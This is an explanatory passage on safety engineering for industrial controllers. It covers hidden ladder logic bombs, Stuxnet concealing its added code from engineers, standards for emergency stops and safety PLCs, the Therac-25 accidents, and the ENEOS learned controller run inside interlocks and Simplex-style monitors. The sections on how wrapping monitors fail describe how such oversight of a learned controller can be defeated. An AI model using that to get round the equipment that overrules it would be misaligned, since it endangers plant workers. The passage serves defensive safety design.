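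Checking a program is harder when someone has tampered with it. A "ladder logic bomb" is malicious control code that stays dormant until a trigger sets it off. *Detecting Ladder Logic Bombs in IEC 61131-3 PLC Programs Using ESBMC-PLC+* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) examines a public collection of 30 programs containing such bombs. The malicious code sits inside function blocks, which appear on a rung as boxes that the reader has to open separately. The boxes have names such as EQ_0, as if they only compared two numbers. A person reading the rungs could easily pass over them, and earlier ladder checkers did not analyze their contents.

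The researchers added the contents of the boxes to the model, along with a counter that detects endless loops. With these additions, ESBMC-PLC+ found all 30 bombs and worked out the inputs that trigger each one. On a second collection, it found 149 of 150 without a false alarm. A later version of that collection included bombs built on nonlinear arithmetic, and there the detection rate fell to 49% because the solver ran out of time. The method also misses any bomb that neither hangs the program nor violates a property someone has specified.

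A checker of this kind examines the program it is given, but the controller may be running something else. This can happen without an attack, because the compiler that translates the program for the PLC can introduce errors. In *K-ST*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) formally defined Structured Text and used hundreds of programs to compare their definition with OpenPLC, an open-source PLC platform. They found five bugs and nine functional defects in OpenPLC's compiler, so an engineer could read a program correctly and still be wrong about what the machine would do.

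Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, exploited the same gap deliberately. It sabotaged uranium centrifuges in Iran by adding its own code to the PLCs that controlled them. Dantas and colleagues describe how that code acted only when the process reached a precise state. The worm also infected the computers on which engineers wrote and inspected PLC programs, and it hid the added code whenever their software read a program back from the controller. An engineer who checked would have seen the readable original program but not the added code that the PLC was also running.

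A clearer programming language would not have exposed the worm. Hydra-matic's electricians could trace a relay panel's wires directly, but people can view a PLC's program only through other software. A plant can reduce its reliance on that software by reading the controller's memory from a separate, trusted computer and comparing it with a stored copy. It can also assign its most important safety functions to hardware that doesn't depend on the program.

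Converting a learned controller into ladder logic would therefore bring real but limited benefits. Technicians could trace a dead output and repair its rung, and software could check the program against stated properties. Technicians might still not understand how the plant behaves as a whole, though, and the notation would not prevent tampering. The benefits also depend on the PLC running the converted program. If the network stays in control and staff see only a readable approximation of it, their screens will show something other than what the controller is running, as happened with Stuxnet, even without an attacker.

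## Emergency stops: hard-wired until 2002, and today's rules for machine learning

For 33 years after General Motors installed the first PLCs, the main American machinery standard kept them out of the most urgent kind of emergency stop. Electricians could read ladder programs throughout that time, but a readable program doesn't guarantee that the machine will stop when the electronics fail or the program contains a mistake. PLC makers eventually found ways to provide that assurance, and anyone who wants to put a learned component in a safety function has to provide it too.

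### The stop button and the 1997 rule

NFPA 79, the National Fire Protection Association's electrical standard for industrial machinery, defines three kinds of stop, as Automation World's *The Latest on Emergency Stops* (2006) explains. A Category 0 stop cuts the power at once, and the machine coasts until friction halts it. A Category 1 stop is controlled, and the motors bring the machine to rest in a safe position before losing power. A Category 2 stop is also controlled but leaves the power on.

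Until 2002, an emergency stop had to be Category 0, which means it cut the power. The 1997 edition required hard-wired electromechanical components for such a stop, according to Control Design's *There's safety in machines* (2007). Software could handle controlled stops.

The motor circuit from the earlier sections shows why. Suppose the electronic switch in the PLC's output has failed and conducts all the time. When the operator presses Stop, the program sets the motor's bit to 0 and the coil on the technician's screen goes dark. The motor keeps running even though the program has worked correctly. Christopher (2006), in *Machine Safety Update*, gives two reasons why PLCs were slow to be used for safety. Failures of solid-state parts are hard to anticipate without sophisticated self-monitoring, and the software offered too little control over who could edit a safety program and which version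 was running.

Hard-wiring made it harder to find out why a machine had stopped. If a machine had 20 emergency stops wired in series and somebody opened a guard, the whole machine lost power, and on a large machine it could take a while to find the device responsible. A PLC with a separate input for each device could have identified it immediately, but for decades factories went without that help in the circuits that mattered most for safety.

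The 2002 edition made an exception for electronic systems. After any single failure, the controller had to shut the machine down safely, keep it off until someone had corrected the fault, and prevent it from starting unexpectedly afterwards. The last condition rules out the fault described earlier, in which a motor starts as soon as somebody resets its overload. The controller also had to protect people as well as hard-wired components would, follow an approved design standard, and be listed for safety use by a testing laboratory. Electromechanical parts still had to make the final break in the power supply. None of the clauses that Christopher reproduces mentions the programming language.

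Automation World describes the 2002 changes as catching up with techniques that Europeans had pioneered during the previous decade. Process plants had also used electronic safety systems for years, according to Control Design. One likely reason is that cutting the power isn't always safe in a process plant. *Electrical Safety, the NFPA and PLC Safety* (Evans, 2013) gives the example of a continuous process that could explode if it stopped abruptly, so the safe response might be to lower a temperature slowly. A relay that just cuts the power can't do that, so the controller has to keep working.

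### How a safety PLC detects its own faults

The methods that made PLCs acceptable came partly from relays. An ordinary relay can fail when the heat of an electric arc welds a contact shut. A safety relay is a circuit of several relays whose contacts are mechanically linked, so that if one contact welds, the others can't return to their resting positions. Take two such relays, K1 and K2, with the motor's current passing through both:

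```
MotorPower     = K1 AND K2
RestartAllowed = K1Released AND K2Released
```

If K1 welds shut, K2 still cuts the power when someone presses the button. K1's monitoring contact can't close, which reveals the fault and keeps RestartAllowed at 0, so the motor won't start again until somebody replaces the relay.

Safety PLCs apply the same idea to electronics. A sidebar in Control Design's *NFPA 79* (2003) lists the differences from a standard PLC: several test points in each logic circuit, more than one device that can interrupt the current in each output, duplicated communication channels, and power supplies that fail in a predictable way. Christopher describes how engineers can get some of this protection from ordinary output modules. They wire the output back to an input, so that the program can compare what it ordered with what happened:

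```
Fault       := Fault OR (NOT MotorOut AND VoltageAtOutput);
ModulePower := NOT Fault;
```

ModulePower controls a separate relay that powers the entire output module. If voltage remains after the program switches the output off, the relay disconnects the module. (A real program would allow a short delay for switching.) These two lines are readable, but they would be useless without the extra wire and relay.

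Safety systems also need regular tests, because an output that has stuck on seems to work normally until somebody tries to turn it off. Let λ be the rate at which a channel develops such hidden dangerous faults, and T the time between tests. A fault is present for half the interval, on average, before a test finds it, so the chance that the channel doesn't work when needed is roughly λT/2. For two independent channels, either of which can stop the machine, the chance that neither works when needed is roughly (λT)²/3. The table uses an invented rate of one fault per million hours.

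| Arrangement | Chance of failing when needed |
|---|---|
| One channel, tested yearly | 1 in 230 |
| One channel, tested monthly | 1 in 2,700 |
| Two independent channels, tested yearly | 1 in 39,000 |
| Two channels, tested yearly, 5% of faults affect both | 1 in 4,100 |

The last row shows how quickly shared faults reduce the benefit of a second channel. A programming mistake is the extreme case, because if both channels run the same program, they fail in the same way at the same moment and duplication doesn't help at all.

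This is why acceptance also depended on IEC 61508, the international standard for safety functions that rely on electronics or software. An appendix to the 2002 edition of NFPA 79 refers designers to it. IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the most demanding. A SIL 3 function that a plant needs less than once a year is allowed to fail between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 times that it is needed. Engineers can estimate how often worn or broken parts will cause a failure, but not how often mistakes in a program will. The standard therefore prescribes how people should specify, write, review, test and change the software, with stricter methods at higher levels.

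ISO 13849-1, a related standard for machine controls, also calls for "readable, understandable, testable and maintainable software" (Main and Hayes, 2014, *Control Systems*). This is in addition to the requirements for redundancy and self-checking, so a clear program can't make up for a missing second channel.

Main and Hayes doubt that all of this effort is well directed. They report that three European machinery companies budgeted €250,000, €300,000 and €350,000 to confirm that their designs met ISO 13849-1, and none changed a design as a result. For one common monitoring method, the standard's table lets engineers claim that the method detects anywhere from 0% to 99% of dangerous faults. Designers may also exclude some faults from the calculation, such as a key breaking off in an interlock switch or workers bypassing a guard. Many accident investigators told Main and Hayes that such causes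 injure people far more often than control failures do, though the two acknowledge that good incident data are scarce. Certification gave buyers a reason to trust safety PLCs, but there is little direct evidence of how many injuries it prevented.

Buyers were still slow to adopt safety PLCs. A year after the 2002 edition, Control Design found no surge in use. American customers still specified hard-wired controls, and one engineer preferred relays because nobody could change them from outside. For him, the ease of modification that had helped the 084 at Hydra-matic was a drawback. *Programmable Safety Controllers Are Slow to Gain Acceptance* (Montague, January 2010) still described customers as hesitant. A product manager at Rockwell Automation told Montague that customers relaxed once they understood that an outside body, such as the German testing organisation TÜV, had certified the equipment.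 Rockwell sells safety PLCs, and neither article gives sales figures, but both describe the same reluctance, a little over six years apart.

### Why ladder logic gets easier treatment

IEC 61511 applies the principles of IEC 61508 to process plants. It sorts programming languages by how much freedom they give the programmer. With a fixed-program language, the user can only adjust settings, as on a configurable pressure sensor. Limited-variability languages, such as ladder diagrams and function blocks, let the user combine ready-made functions. Full-variability languages, such as C or assembly language, allow almost anything a computer can do.

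IEC 61511 has its own requirements, up to SIL 3, for programs in the two restricted kinds of language. Safety programs in a full-variability language have to meet the more demanding software part of IEC 61508 instead. ISO 13849-1 makes a similar distinction for machines.

The treatment is lighter mainly because the plant's engineers only connect parts that have already passed an assessment. The maker of a safety PLC writes the operating software, the compiler and the function blocks in a full-variability language, and an outside body assesses them once under IEC 61508. There are also fewer kinds of mistake to look for, because a ladder program can't reserve memory while it runs or overwrite an arbitrary address, and without loops it takes a predictable time per scan. Process engineers, even those who aren't software specialists, can compare the program line by line with a table of which conditions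 must trigger which action.

These restrictions don't guarantee correct logic. Swapping the two rungs of the parts counter, as in the previous section, breaks the counter, even though the program is still written in the limited language. The malicious function blocks in the test collections also show that a reviewer who relies on ready-made blocks needs to know where they came from.

A neural network doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. The small network for the motor uses only multiplication, addition and comparison, so it could be written in a limited language, with no loops and a fixed running time. The language would satisfy the definition, but an engineer couldn't do the review that justifies the lighter treatment, because the weight 0.9 doesn't correspond to any line in the table of conditions.

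### Therac-25: the same mistake with and without interlocks

The Therac-25 accidents are some of the clearest evidence for keeping protection outside the software. The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) and controlled by a PDP-11, a DEC minicomputer. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three of them died from their injuries. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened.

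The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. To make X-rays, a turntable moved a metal target into place and the machine fired an electron beam at it, about 100 times as strong as the beam used for electron treatment. The greatest danger was therefore the strong beam with no target in its path. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that prevented this. AECL left those out of the Therac-25 and relied on the software.

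In Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, an operator typed "x" for X-ray by mistake, then changed it to "e" for electron. The software took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets, and the quick, experienced operator finished the correction within that time. One part of the program used the new entry to position the turntable while another kept the beam settings for X-rays, so the patient received the strong beam without the target. The screen showed only "Malfunction 54", and the machine let the operator continue with a single keystroke, which produced a second overdose. The same thing happened to another patient at the hospital three weeks later.

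The Therac-20's software contained the same mistake. At a teaching centre in Chicago, students who typed unusual sequences of entries kept blowing fuses and tripping circuit breakers on that machine, because its hardware interlocks were blocking the dangerous combination. Nobody recognised this as a software problem until a physicist there heard about the Texas accidents and investigated. Although the two machines differed in other ways, comparing them is close to an experiment on hardware interlocks, since the same mistake led to a fatal overdose only on the machine without them.

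AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out software errors because testing had reduced them and software doesn't wear out, according to the company. Yet it put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion. The January 1987 accident in Yakima, Washington, had a different cause from the Tyler mistake, and fixing that mistake wouldn't have prevented it. The program checked the turntable only when a variable was not zero. The variable went up by one on each pass and returned to zero on every 256th, so the program skipped the check on that pass. AECL's eventual corrections included independent hardware that could shut off the beam.

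The Therac-25's program was written in assembly language, and several of its tasks shared variables. A PLC program with a fixed scan order would have been easier to review, but this would have helped only if AECL had looked for software errors. An interlock on the turntable works even if no one has considered how fast an operator might type.

### The rules for learned components in December 2026

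The most detailed guide is ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024. As a technical report, it explains and advises but sets no requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical edition. According to the report, established safety standards don't cover AI, and some forbid it. IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

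TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I can meet existing safety standards. Class II can't meet them fully, but additional methods can compensate. For Class III, nobody yet knows a sufficient set of methods. One system can contain technology from more than one class. The software library that multiplies a network's weights may be Class I, because programmers wrote it and can review it in the usual way. The trained model that runs on it is more likely Class II or III.

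The report also distinguishes levels of use. The examples in the table are illustrations and do not come from the report.

| Level | Place of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, able to make its decisions | A network stops a press when it detects a hand in a camera image |
| A2 | In the safety system, without making its decisions | A network looks for signs of wear in a contactor |
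| B1 | Only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | An AI system drafts the code of an interlock |
| B2 | Only in development, for a function that can't | An AI system helps to design a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | A network runs a pump and affects how often an interlock has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it | A network forecasts electricity prices on a separate computer |

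At levels A1 to C, TR 5469 has an approach for Classes I and II but none for Class III. It also assumes training has finished before the system goes into use. At level D, any class is possible, and the network may keep learning while it runs.

Level C matters most for a wrapped controller. Suppose an interlock fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If the conventional controller lets the process reach the interlock's limit once in 20 years, a dangerous event will occur about once in 20,000 years on average. If a learned controller runs closer to the limit and reaches it every two years, that becomes once in 2,000 years, even though the interlock is as reliable as before. Engineers therefore can't ignore the network just because it is outside the safety function.

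TR 5469 describes several ways to contain a learned component. Separate logic can limit its actions, or a monitor can hand control to a conventional back-up or switch the machine off. The limits have to allow for momentum. If a tank's level rises by 2 centimetres a second and its inlet valve takes 10 seconds to close, the supervisor has to start closing the valve when the level is still 20 centimetres below full. TR 5469 also warns that when there are many inputs, simple limits on each one are unlikely to reveal gaps in the training data. A temperature and a pressure may each be normal even though the training data never included that combination.

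It also explains why learned models are hard to verify. Training data take the place of a written specification, so there are no separate statements to trace and test. Engineers can usually test each protective measure in conventional software by itself, but if they add training data to deal with one hazard in a neural network, the new weights may also change how it handles the others. Similarly, raising one weight in the motor network from 8 to 11 disabled its stop.

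TR 5469 suggests that people can sometimes extract what a model has learned and rewrite it as conventional software, which resembles the move from relays to ladder logic. If they could explain its behaviour completely, it could in theory count as Class I. But TR 5469 also notes that even decision trees soon become too complex to understand in real applications.

Binding requirements for designers are still to come. A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will turn much of this advice into a technical specification. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, the first part sets requirements for AI inside safety functions, for conventional safety functions around AI, and for AI as a development tool. That part was still in development in spring 2026. The part with worked examples was a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according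 to the entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

European law is further along, though incomplete. The Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It requires an independent body, rather than the manufacturer, to certify safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, as well as learned safety functions built into a machine. The wording leaves some doubt about whether this covers a network that engineers train once and then freeze, since its behaviour came from learning but no longer evolves.

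Until this summer, such components also faced the technical requirements of the EU's AI Act. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved machinery to a part of the Act where most of those requirements don't apply directly. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, on matters such as risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight, to apply by 2 August 2028. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from the German commission for occupational safety standards, describes the change as a late and long-contested amendment. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) concludes that the change's effect will depend on what the Commission writes. Until harmonised standards for AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers may use those made for the AI Act.

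The Omnibus also narrows the meaning of "safety component". AI that only optimises performance or automates a task for convenience doesn't count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A network that saves electricity in a cooling system could count or not, depending on what happens when it gives a bad command. A reliable interlock might keep it out of the high-risk category, but the text doesn't settle whether regulators should judge the network with or without its wrapper. Separate rules in the AI Act apply from 2 December 2027 to AI safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

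In December 2025, the American security agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and partners in several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, guidance on using AI in the computer systems that control physical equipment. It recommends that people stay responsible for safety decisions and that plants keep a way to run without the AI. It also says that large language models almost certainly shouldn't make safety decisions in such plants. Following the guidance doesn't earn a plant a certificate.

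### Which conditions can a learned component meet?

| Condition for a safety PLC | Learned component in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A single hardware fault leads to a safe stop | Achievable with certified hardware |
| No restart before repair, and none by surprise | Achievable with conventional logic outside the network |
| Electromechanical parts remove the power | Achievable without changes |
| Two channels rarely fail together | Doubtful if both learned from similar data |
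| Protection equals that of hard-wired parts | Provable in simple cases, otherwise a matter of statistics |
| Software is readable and testable | Testable, but the weights are not readable |
| The design follows an approved standard | No established standard for the trained model |
| An outside body certifies it | Soon compulsory for some uses in the EU, but without harmonised machinery standards for AI |

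The conditions in the first three rows concern the equipment around the model, and engineers can meet them with existing methods for safety PLCs. But the network's output can be wrong even when the hardware works, and two identical copies would produce the same wrong output. The outputs of networks with different designs might differ more often, but TR 5469 warns that testing one model against another is likely to miss errors when both come from the same training data. In the earlier calculation, most of the benefit of a second channel was already gone when the channels shared 5% of their faults, and nobody knows in advance what the percentage would be for two such networks.

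Testing can partly replace a readable program. To show with 95% confidence that a component fails on fewer than one in 1,000 occasions, engineers need about 3,000 independent tests without a failure. That may be feasible for a camera that watches for hands. For a function that works continuously and is allowed at most one dangerous failure in ten million hours, the same method would take about 3,400 years of operation. Simulation can run faster than real time, but then the result depends on how well the simulator matches the machine. The results also apply only to the weights tested, so after retraining, engineers would have to repeat the tests or argue that the old results still hold.

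Formal verification avoids this problem when someone can state precisely what the network must do. For example, the motor network provably keeps the motor off whenever Stop is 1. But anyone who can state that rule can also program it in one rung, so the safety function doesn't need a network. Learned components are most useful for tasks such as recognising a hand in an image, where nobody can write down which combinations of pixels count as a hand. Those tasks have no complete specification to verify the network against.

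This gap is larger than it was for PLCs. A safety PLC ran rules that engineers had written, and its makers had to show that the hardware and software would carry them out. For a learned component, someone also has to show that the rule is right. Small, frozen networks with few inputs are probably the best candidates, especially where engineers can prove limits on their outputs.

For most other learned controllers, the practical choice today is to keep them outside the safety function and let separate equipment overrule them, as the interlocks do at a chemical plant run by the Japanese company ENEOS. NFPA 79 restricted ordinary PLCs similarly in 1997. They could run the machine, but the emergency stop had to work without them.

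## A chemical plant run by a learned controller inside fixed limits

ENEOS Materials makes butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, at its plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. One of the plant's distillation columns separates the butadiene from other substances that boil at almost the same temperature. A learned controller first took over two of the column's valves in January 2022, when the plant still belonged to the chemical company JSR. It sets the valves within fixed limits, and the plant's interlocks and operators can override it.

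### Two valves that people had to adjust by hand

The operators had to balance two conflicting aims. They had to keep the liquid in the column at a steady level, because fluctuations harmed the product, but they also wanted to heat the column with as much waste heat as possible, because steam had to make up any shortfall. Rain or snow could upset this balance by suddenly changing the air temperature, so operators adjusted the two valves about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*.

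Most control loops in chemical plants use PID control, which sets a valve from the current error, the error accumulated so far and how fast the error is changing. Advanced process control adds a mathematical model that predicts the process and sets the PID loops' targets. The plant's distributed control system (DCS) runs its conventional loops, alarms and operator screens. In an interview for Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, the plant's staff said they had tried to automate the valves with both advanced process control and the DCS, but neither worked.

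The learned controller therefore replaced manual work rather than a readable program. Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS Materials, told an industry conference in 2026 that the team had avoided loops where conventional control already worked well.

### How the algorithm learns

The controller uses an algorithm called Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP). The automation company Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed it in 2018 from KDPP, a reinforcement-learning algorithm for robots. *Applying Reinforcement Learning to Real Equipment System for Process Control* (Takami, Asahizawa and Matsubara, 2020) describes a small experiment that used KDPP on a training rig with three water tanks, one above another. The aim was to hold the bottom tank at 30% full by adjusting a valve that controlled the flow into the top tank. This is hard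 to do by hand, because the water takes time to run through the other two tanks.

Every two seconds, the algorithm chose one of five moves: open the valve by 1 or 3 percentage points, close it by 1 or 3, or leave it alone. The reward depended only on the level in the bottom tank:

```
reward = 0.1 × (30 − |level − 30|)
```

The reward is 3 at the target, 2 at a level of 20% or 40%, and 0 when the tank is empty.

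KDPP gives every combination of situation and move a number called a preference. During training it chooses moves at random, but moves with higher preferences are more likely. Cui (2017), in *Practical Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Complex Robot Systems with High Dimensional States*, gives the update rule, which in words is:

```
new preference = old preference + reward
                 + γ × (average preference in the next situation)
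                 − (average preference in this situation)
```

The averages give more weight to the better moves, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If all preferences start at zero, then in the first round a move that brings the level to 30% gets a preference of 3, and one that brings it to 25% gets 2.5. In later rounds, the term with γ credits earlier moves for the rewards that follow them, so the algorithm can learn to start closing the valve before the level reaches 30%.

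Two features keep the number of trials low. The update penalises large departures from the previous policy, so a few misleading measurements can't undo what the algorithm has already learned. KDPP also estimates the preferences in a new situation by comparing it with stored ones, using a measure of similarity called a kernel. It stores a new situation only if those already stored can't approximate it well. In Cui's simulation of a robot arm with five joints, fewer than 200 stored samples were enough, while a full grid would have needed more than 1.2 million points.

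An engineer could list every stored situation and its weight, but no single entry is a rule like "close the valve when the level is high", because each decision depends on a weighted sum over many entries.

The "factorial" part deals with plants that have many valves. If each valve has five possible moves, two valves have 25 combinations and ten valves have 9,765,625. *Apparatus, Method, Program, and Recording Medium to Output Recommended Control Conditions* (Matsubara, Cui and colleagues, 2021), the patent on the method, gives each valve its own learner, so ten learners consider only 50 moves between them. The learners train separately but can read the same sensors and each other's valve settings, which lets them coordinate indirectly. *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2020) tested a related algorithm on a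 simulated chemical plant. The algorithm performed comparably to a leading controller built on a model of the plant.

On the three-tank rig, training took 30 trials and about four hours. The learned policy settled the level to within 5% of the target in 82 seconds, compared with 208 seconds for PID. PID was more accurate once settled, with an average level of 29.96% against 31.36%. With an earlier setting, in which the algorithm read the sensors once per move instead of four times, the level never settled reliably. The program learned by itself only after engineers had chosen suitable measurements, moves and rewards.

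### Eighteen months from simulator to direct control

The Yokkaichi project began in August 2020. The team could not let an untrained algorithm experiment on a working column, so they built a simulator of the plant and trained the controller there. Engineers then compared its decisions with past operating records, including how it would have acted when problems occurred (Yokogawa, 2022). If its behaviour was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear, they trained it further.

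For the next six months, the controller only made suggestions, and operators typed the ones they accepted into the DCS. This exposed differences between the simulator and the real column while people still made every decision. But when an operator rejected a bad suggestion, the column never reached the situation it would have caused, so the team couldn't see whether the controller would have recovered from its own mistake.

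The controller then began to set the valves directly, inside several layers of protection. Rule-based limits restricted its outputs. The existing DCS alarms and interlocks and the emergency shutdown equipment stayed active. Operators could stop the controller at any time and return to conventional DCS operation, and the team had planned how to respond if the controller malfunctioned. These layers also kept the learned controller out of the safety functions, which must meet the certification rules described in the previous section.

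From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the controller ran the valves for 840 hours. No operator had to take over, and all of the product met its specification.

### The operators' telephone calls

During those five weeks, operators called a member of the plant's staff several times to ask if they could stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of.

Operators knew from the limits how far the controller could go, but not why it had just moved a valve. If a ladder program had made the move, they could have looked for the contact responsible on the live display. Yokogawa lists "explainable operation" among the algorithm's benefits, and engineers had rejected behaviour they couldn't explain. But an explanation that satisfies engineers in a review doesn't help an operator understand a valve movement as it happens.

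The operators became comfortable with the controller, apparently because it kept working. Staff also said they learn new techniques by watching it, since a person can't work both valves at once. Limiting the controller to moves the operators already knew would probably have prevented some of the improvement.

### What the results support

The controller ran for almost a year in the field test, while the outside temperature varied by about 40°C. According to Yokogawa (2023), it used 40% less steam than operators had used to maintain the column's level manually. The saving is for this column, not the whole plant, and is measured against operators who made adjustments every 15 minutes. A better conventional controller might have achieved part of it, although the plant's own attempts to build one had failed.

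Yokogawa's accounts differ on what happened after a maintenance shutdown early in the test. In its 2023 announcement, the company cites its ability to keep using the same model after changes to the plant as a sign of robustness. In the staff interview, a new and more stable version started in April 2022, after the shutdown. Yokogawa may be counting the two versions as one model in the announcement. The difference matters because the 840 hours came before April, and results from one set of weights don't automatically apply to another.

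Sakura said that by 2026 the controller had been in use for more than four years without problems caused by the model. Sakura spoke at Yokogawa's conference, and Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's report, so all of this evidence comes from the two companies. The long use is still more persuasive than the percentages, because the plant could have gone back to manual control on any day.

Four years is about 35,000 hours. If no problem occurred in that time, and conditions stay the same, engineers can be 95% confident that the controller causes fewer than one problem per 12,000 hours, or about 16 months. That is good for a production controller, but a demanding safety function may be allowed only one dangerous failure in ten million hours, so the plant still needs its interlocks. It would also help to know how often the interlocks have acted, since a controller that runs close to the limits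 relies on them more.

### Simplex: a complex controller with a simple one behind it

The general method for this kind of wrapping is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha set out in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) summarises it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

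*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with two sorting programs, one fast but too complicated to verify and the other slow but proved correct. The system lets the fast program rearrange a list but not add, remove or change any item, then checks in a single pass that the list is in order. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead. The final list is always correct, even if a person takes the place of the fast program.

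There is often no way to check whether a valve command is correct, so Sha proposes checking where the command could lead. The system accepts a command from the complex controller if the simple controller could recover from any state that might result, and rejects it otherwise. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real example. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated, while its secondary controller uses the older, simpler control laws of the 747. In normal flight, the aircraft should stay within the range that the secondary controller can handle.

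A Simplex system has an advanced controller, a simple trusted one and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers have to design the switching rule for each application, as *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) points out. The trusted controller can be less capable than the advanced one, according to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026). It may waste steam or stop production, as long as it keeps the plant safe. But it has to run on time, and faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt it. Canadian nuclear regulation similarly requires a power plant's safety and control systems to be completely separate, as *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity* notes.

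Yokkaichi fits this pattern only loosely. Going back to conventional operation means people adjust these two valves by hand again. The trusted controller is therefore partly human, and so is the monitor, since operators can decide when to switch. A mathematical proof can't cover their judgement, and the fallback will weaken if they lose practice over years of automatic operation.

### One rung that protects a tank

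The switching rule is easier to see in a tank that must never fill above 3.0 metres. A network decides when to open the inlet valve. In the worst case, with the outlet blocked and the inlet fully open, the level rises 0.05 metres per second. The PLC checks the level once a second. The valve takes 4 seconds to close, and the flow falls steadily to zero during that time.

The PLC has to start closing the valve early enough to allow for both delays. If the level reaches the switching point just after a check, the tank fills at the full rate for another second. While the valve closes, the average flow is half the full flow, so those 4 seconds add as much water as 2 seconds with the valve open. The switching level is therefore:

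```
3.0 − 0.05 × (1 + 4/2) = 2.85 m
```

The table follows the worst case, starting with a check that finds the level a hair below 2.85 metres.

| Seconds after that check | Valve opening | Level (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2.850 |
| 1 | 100% | 2.900 |
| 2 | 75% | 2.944 |
| 3 | 50% | 2.975 |
| 4 | 25% | 2.994 |
| 5 | 0% | 3.000 |

The protection fits on one rung. Its second contact is a comparison that stays closed while the level is below 2.85 metres:

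```
|   NetworkOpen      Level < 2.85       InletOpen  |
|-------[ ]--------------[ ]---------------( )-----|
```

The calculation doesn't depend on the network's weights, so the limit holds even if the network is badly trained or random, and engineers can retrain it without repeating the calculation. They also don't need to prove anything about the network itself, whereas the CERN cooling project set out to provide such a proof.

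With this rung alone, the valve might open and close repeatedly as the level hovers around 2.85 metres. Engineers would usually add a latch that keeps the valve shut until the level falls to, say, 2.70 metres:

```
HoldShut  := (Level >= 2.85 OR HoldShut) AND Level >= 2.70;
InletOpen := NetworkOpen AND NOT HoldShut;
```

The first line has the same form as the motor's start and stop rung, so any technician who can read that rung can also read this line.

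### How the protection can fail

The rung assumes that closing the inlet is safe, which is true if the liquid upstream can stay where it is or go elsewhere. Some processes can't safely stop at once. An aircraft can't stop in the air, so the Boeing 777 needs a second controller where the tank needs only one contact. The reactor mentioned in the previous section, which could explode after an abrupt stop, needs a fallback that cools it slowly.

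The calculation also relies on a correct model of the plant. If the valve gets sticky and takes 8 seconds to close, the level can reach 2.85 + 0.05 × (1 + 8/2) = 3.10 metres, and the tank overflows even though the PLC has executed the rung correctly. A new pump that fills the tank faster has a similar effect. Engineers can guard against this by timing the valve regularly and recalculating the limit whenever the plant changes. For more complicated plants, the hard part is working out which states the simple controller can recover from. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that this knowledge limits how good a switching rule can be.

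A wrapper can't respond to a hazard that no sensor measures. If the level sensor sticks at 2.4 metres, the contact stays closed while the tank overflows. A separate float switch would solve that problem, but it wouldn't detect the wrong chemical coming through the inlet while the tank level is normal.

Finally, the limits may be too tight for the network to be useful. If the valve took 60 seconds to close, the switching level would drop to 3.0 − 0.05 × (1 + 60/2) = 1.45 metres, and more than half of the tank would stay empty. A network that saved money by keeping the tank nearly full would lose most of its benefit. The Yokkaichi plant probably didn't have this problem because it runs best well inside the limits. The controller there keeps the level within 5% of its target, and the staff would like to reduce that to 2%, so better control means staying further from the limits.

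Researchers have tried to reduce unnecessary switching. In a variant called Neural Simplex, the trusted controller passes some information to the complex one, which leads to fewer fallbacks, according to *Synergistic Simplex* (2026).

### Correcting a command instead of taking over

A supervisor can also allow the network a wider range of commands by calculating which ones are safe at each moment. Suppose the network can set the valve anywhere from 0 to 100% open, and the flow is proportional to the opening. Suppose also that the level is 2.95 metres, the valve is 40% open and the network's output is 80%.

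The simple rung would have shut the valve already. But if the opening stays at 50% or less, the level can rise by at most 0.025 metres before the next check. Closing the valve from there takes 2 seconds and adds at most another 0.025 metres. The tank stays within its limit, so every opening up to 50% is safe. There are several ways to use this information:

| Method | Result when the network's output is 80% |
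|---|---|
| Switching at 2.85 m | The valve is shut |
| Shielding | A preset safe command replaces the output, such as "stay at 40%" |
| Masking | The network can choose only from openings up to 50% |
| Projection | The valve opens to 50%, the nearest permitted value |

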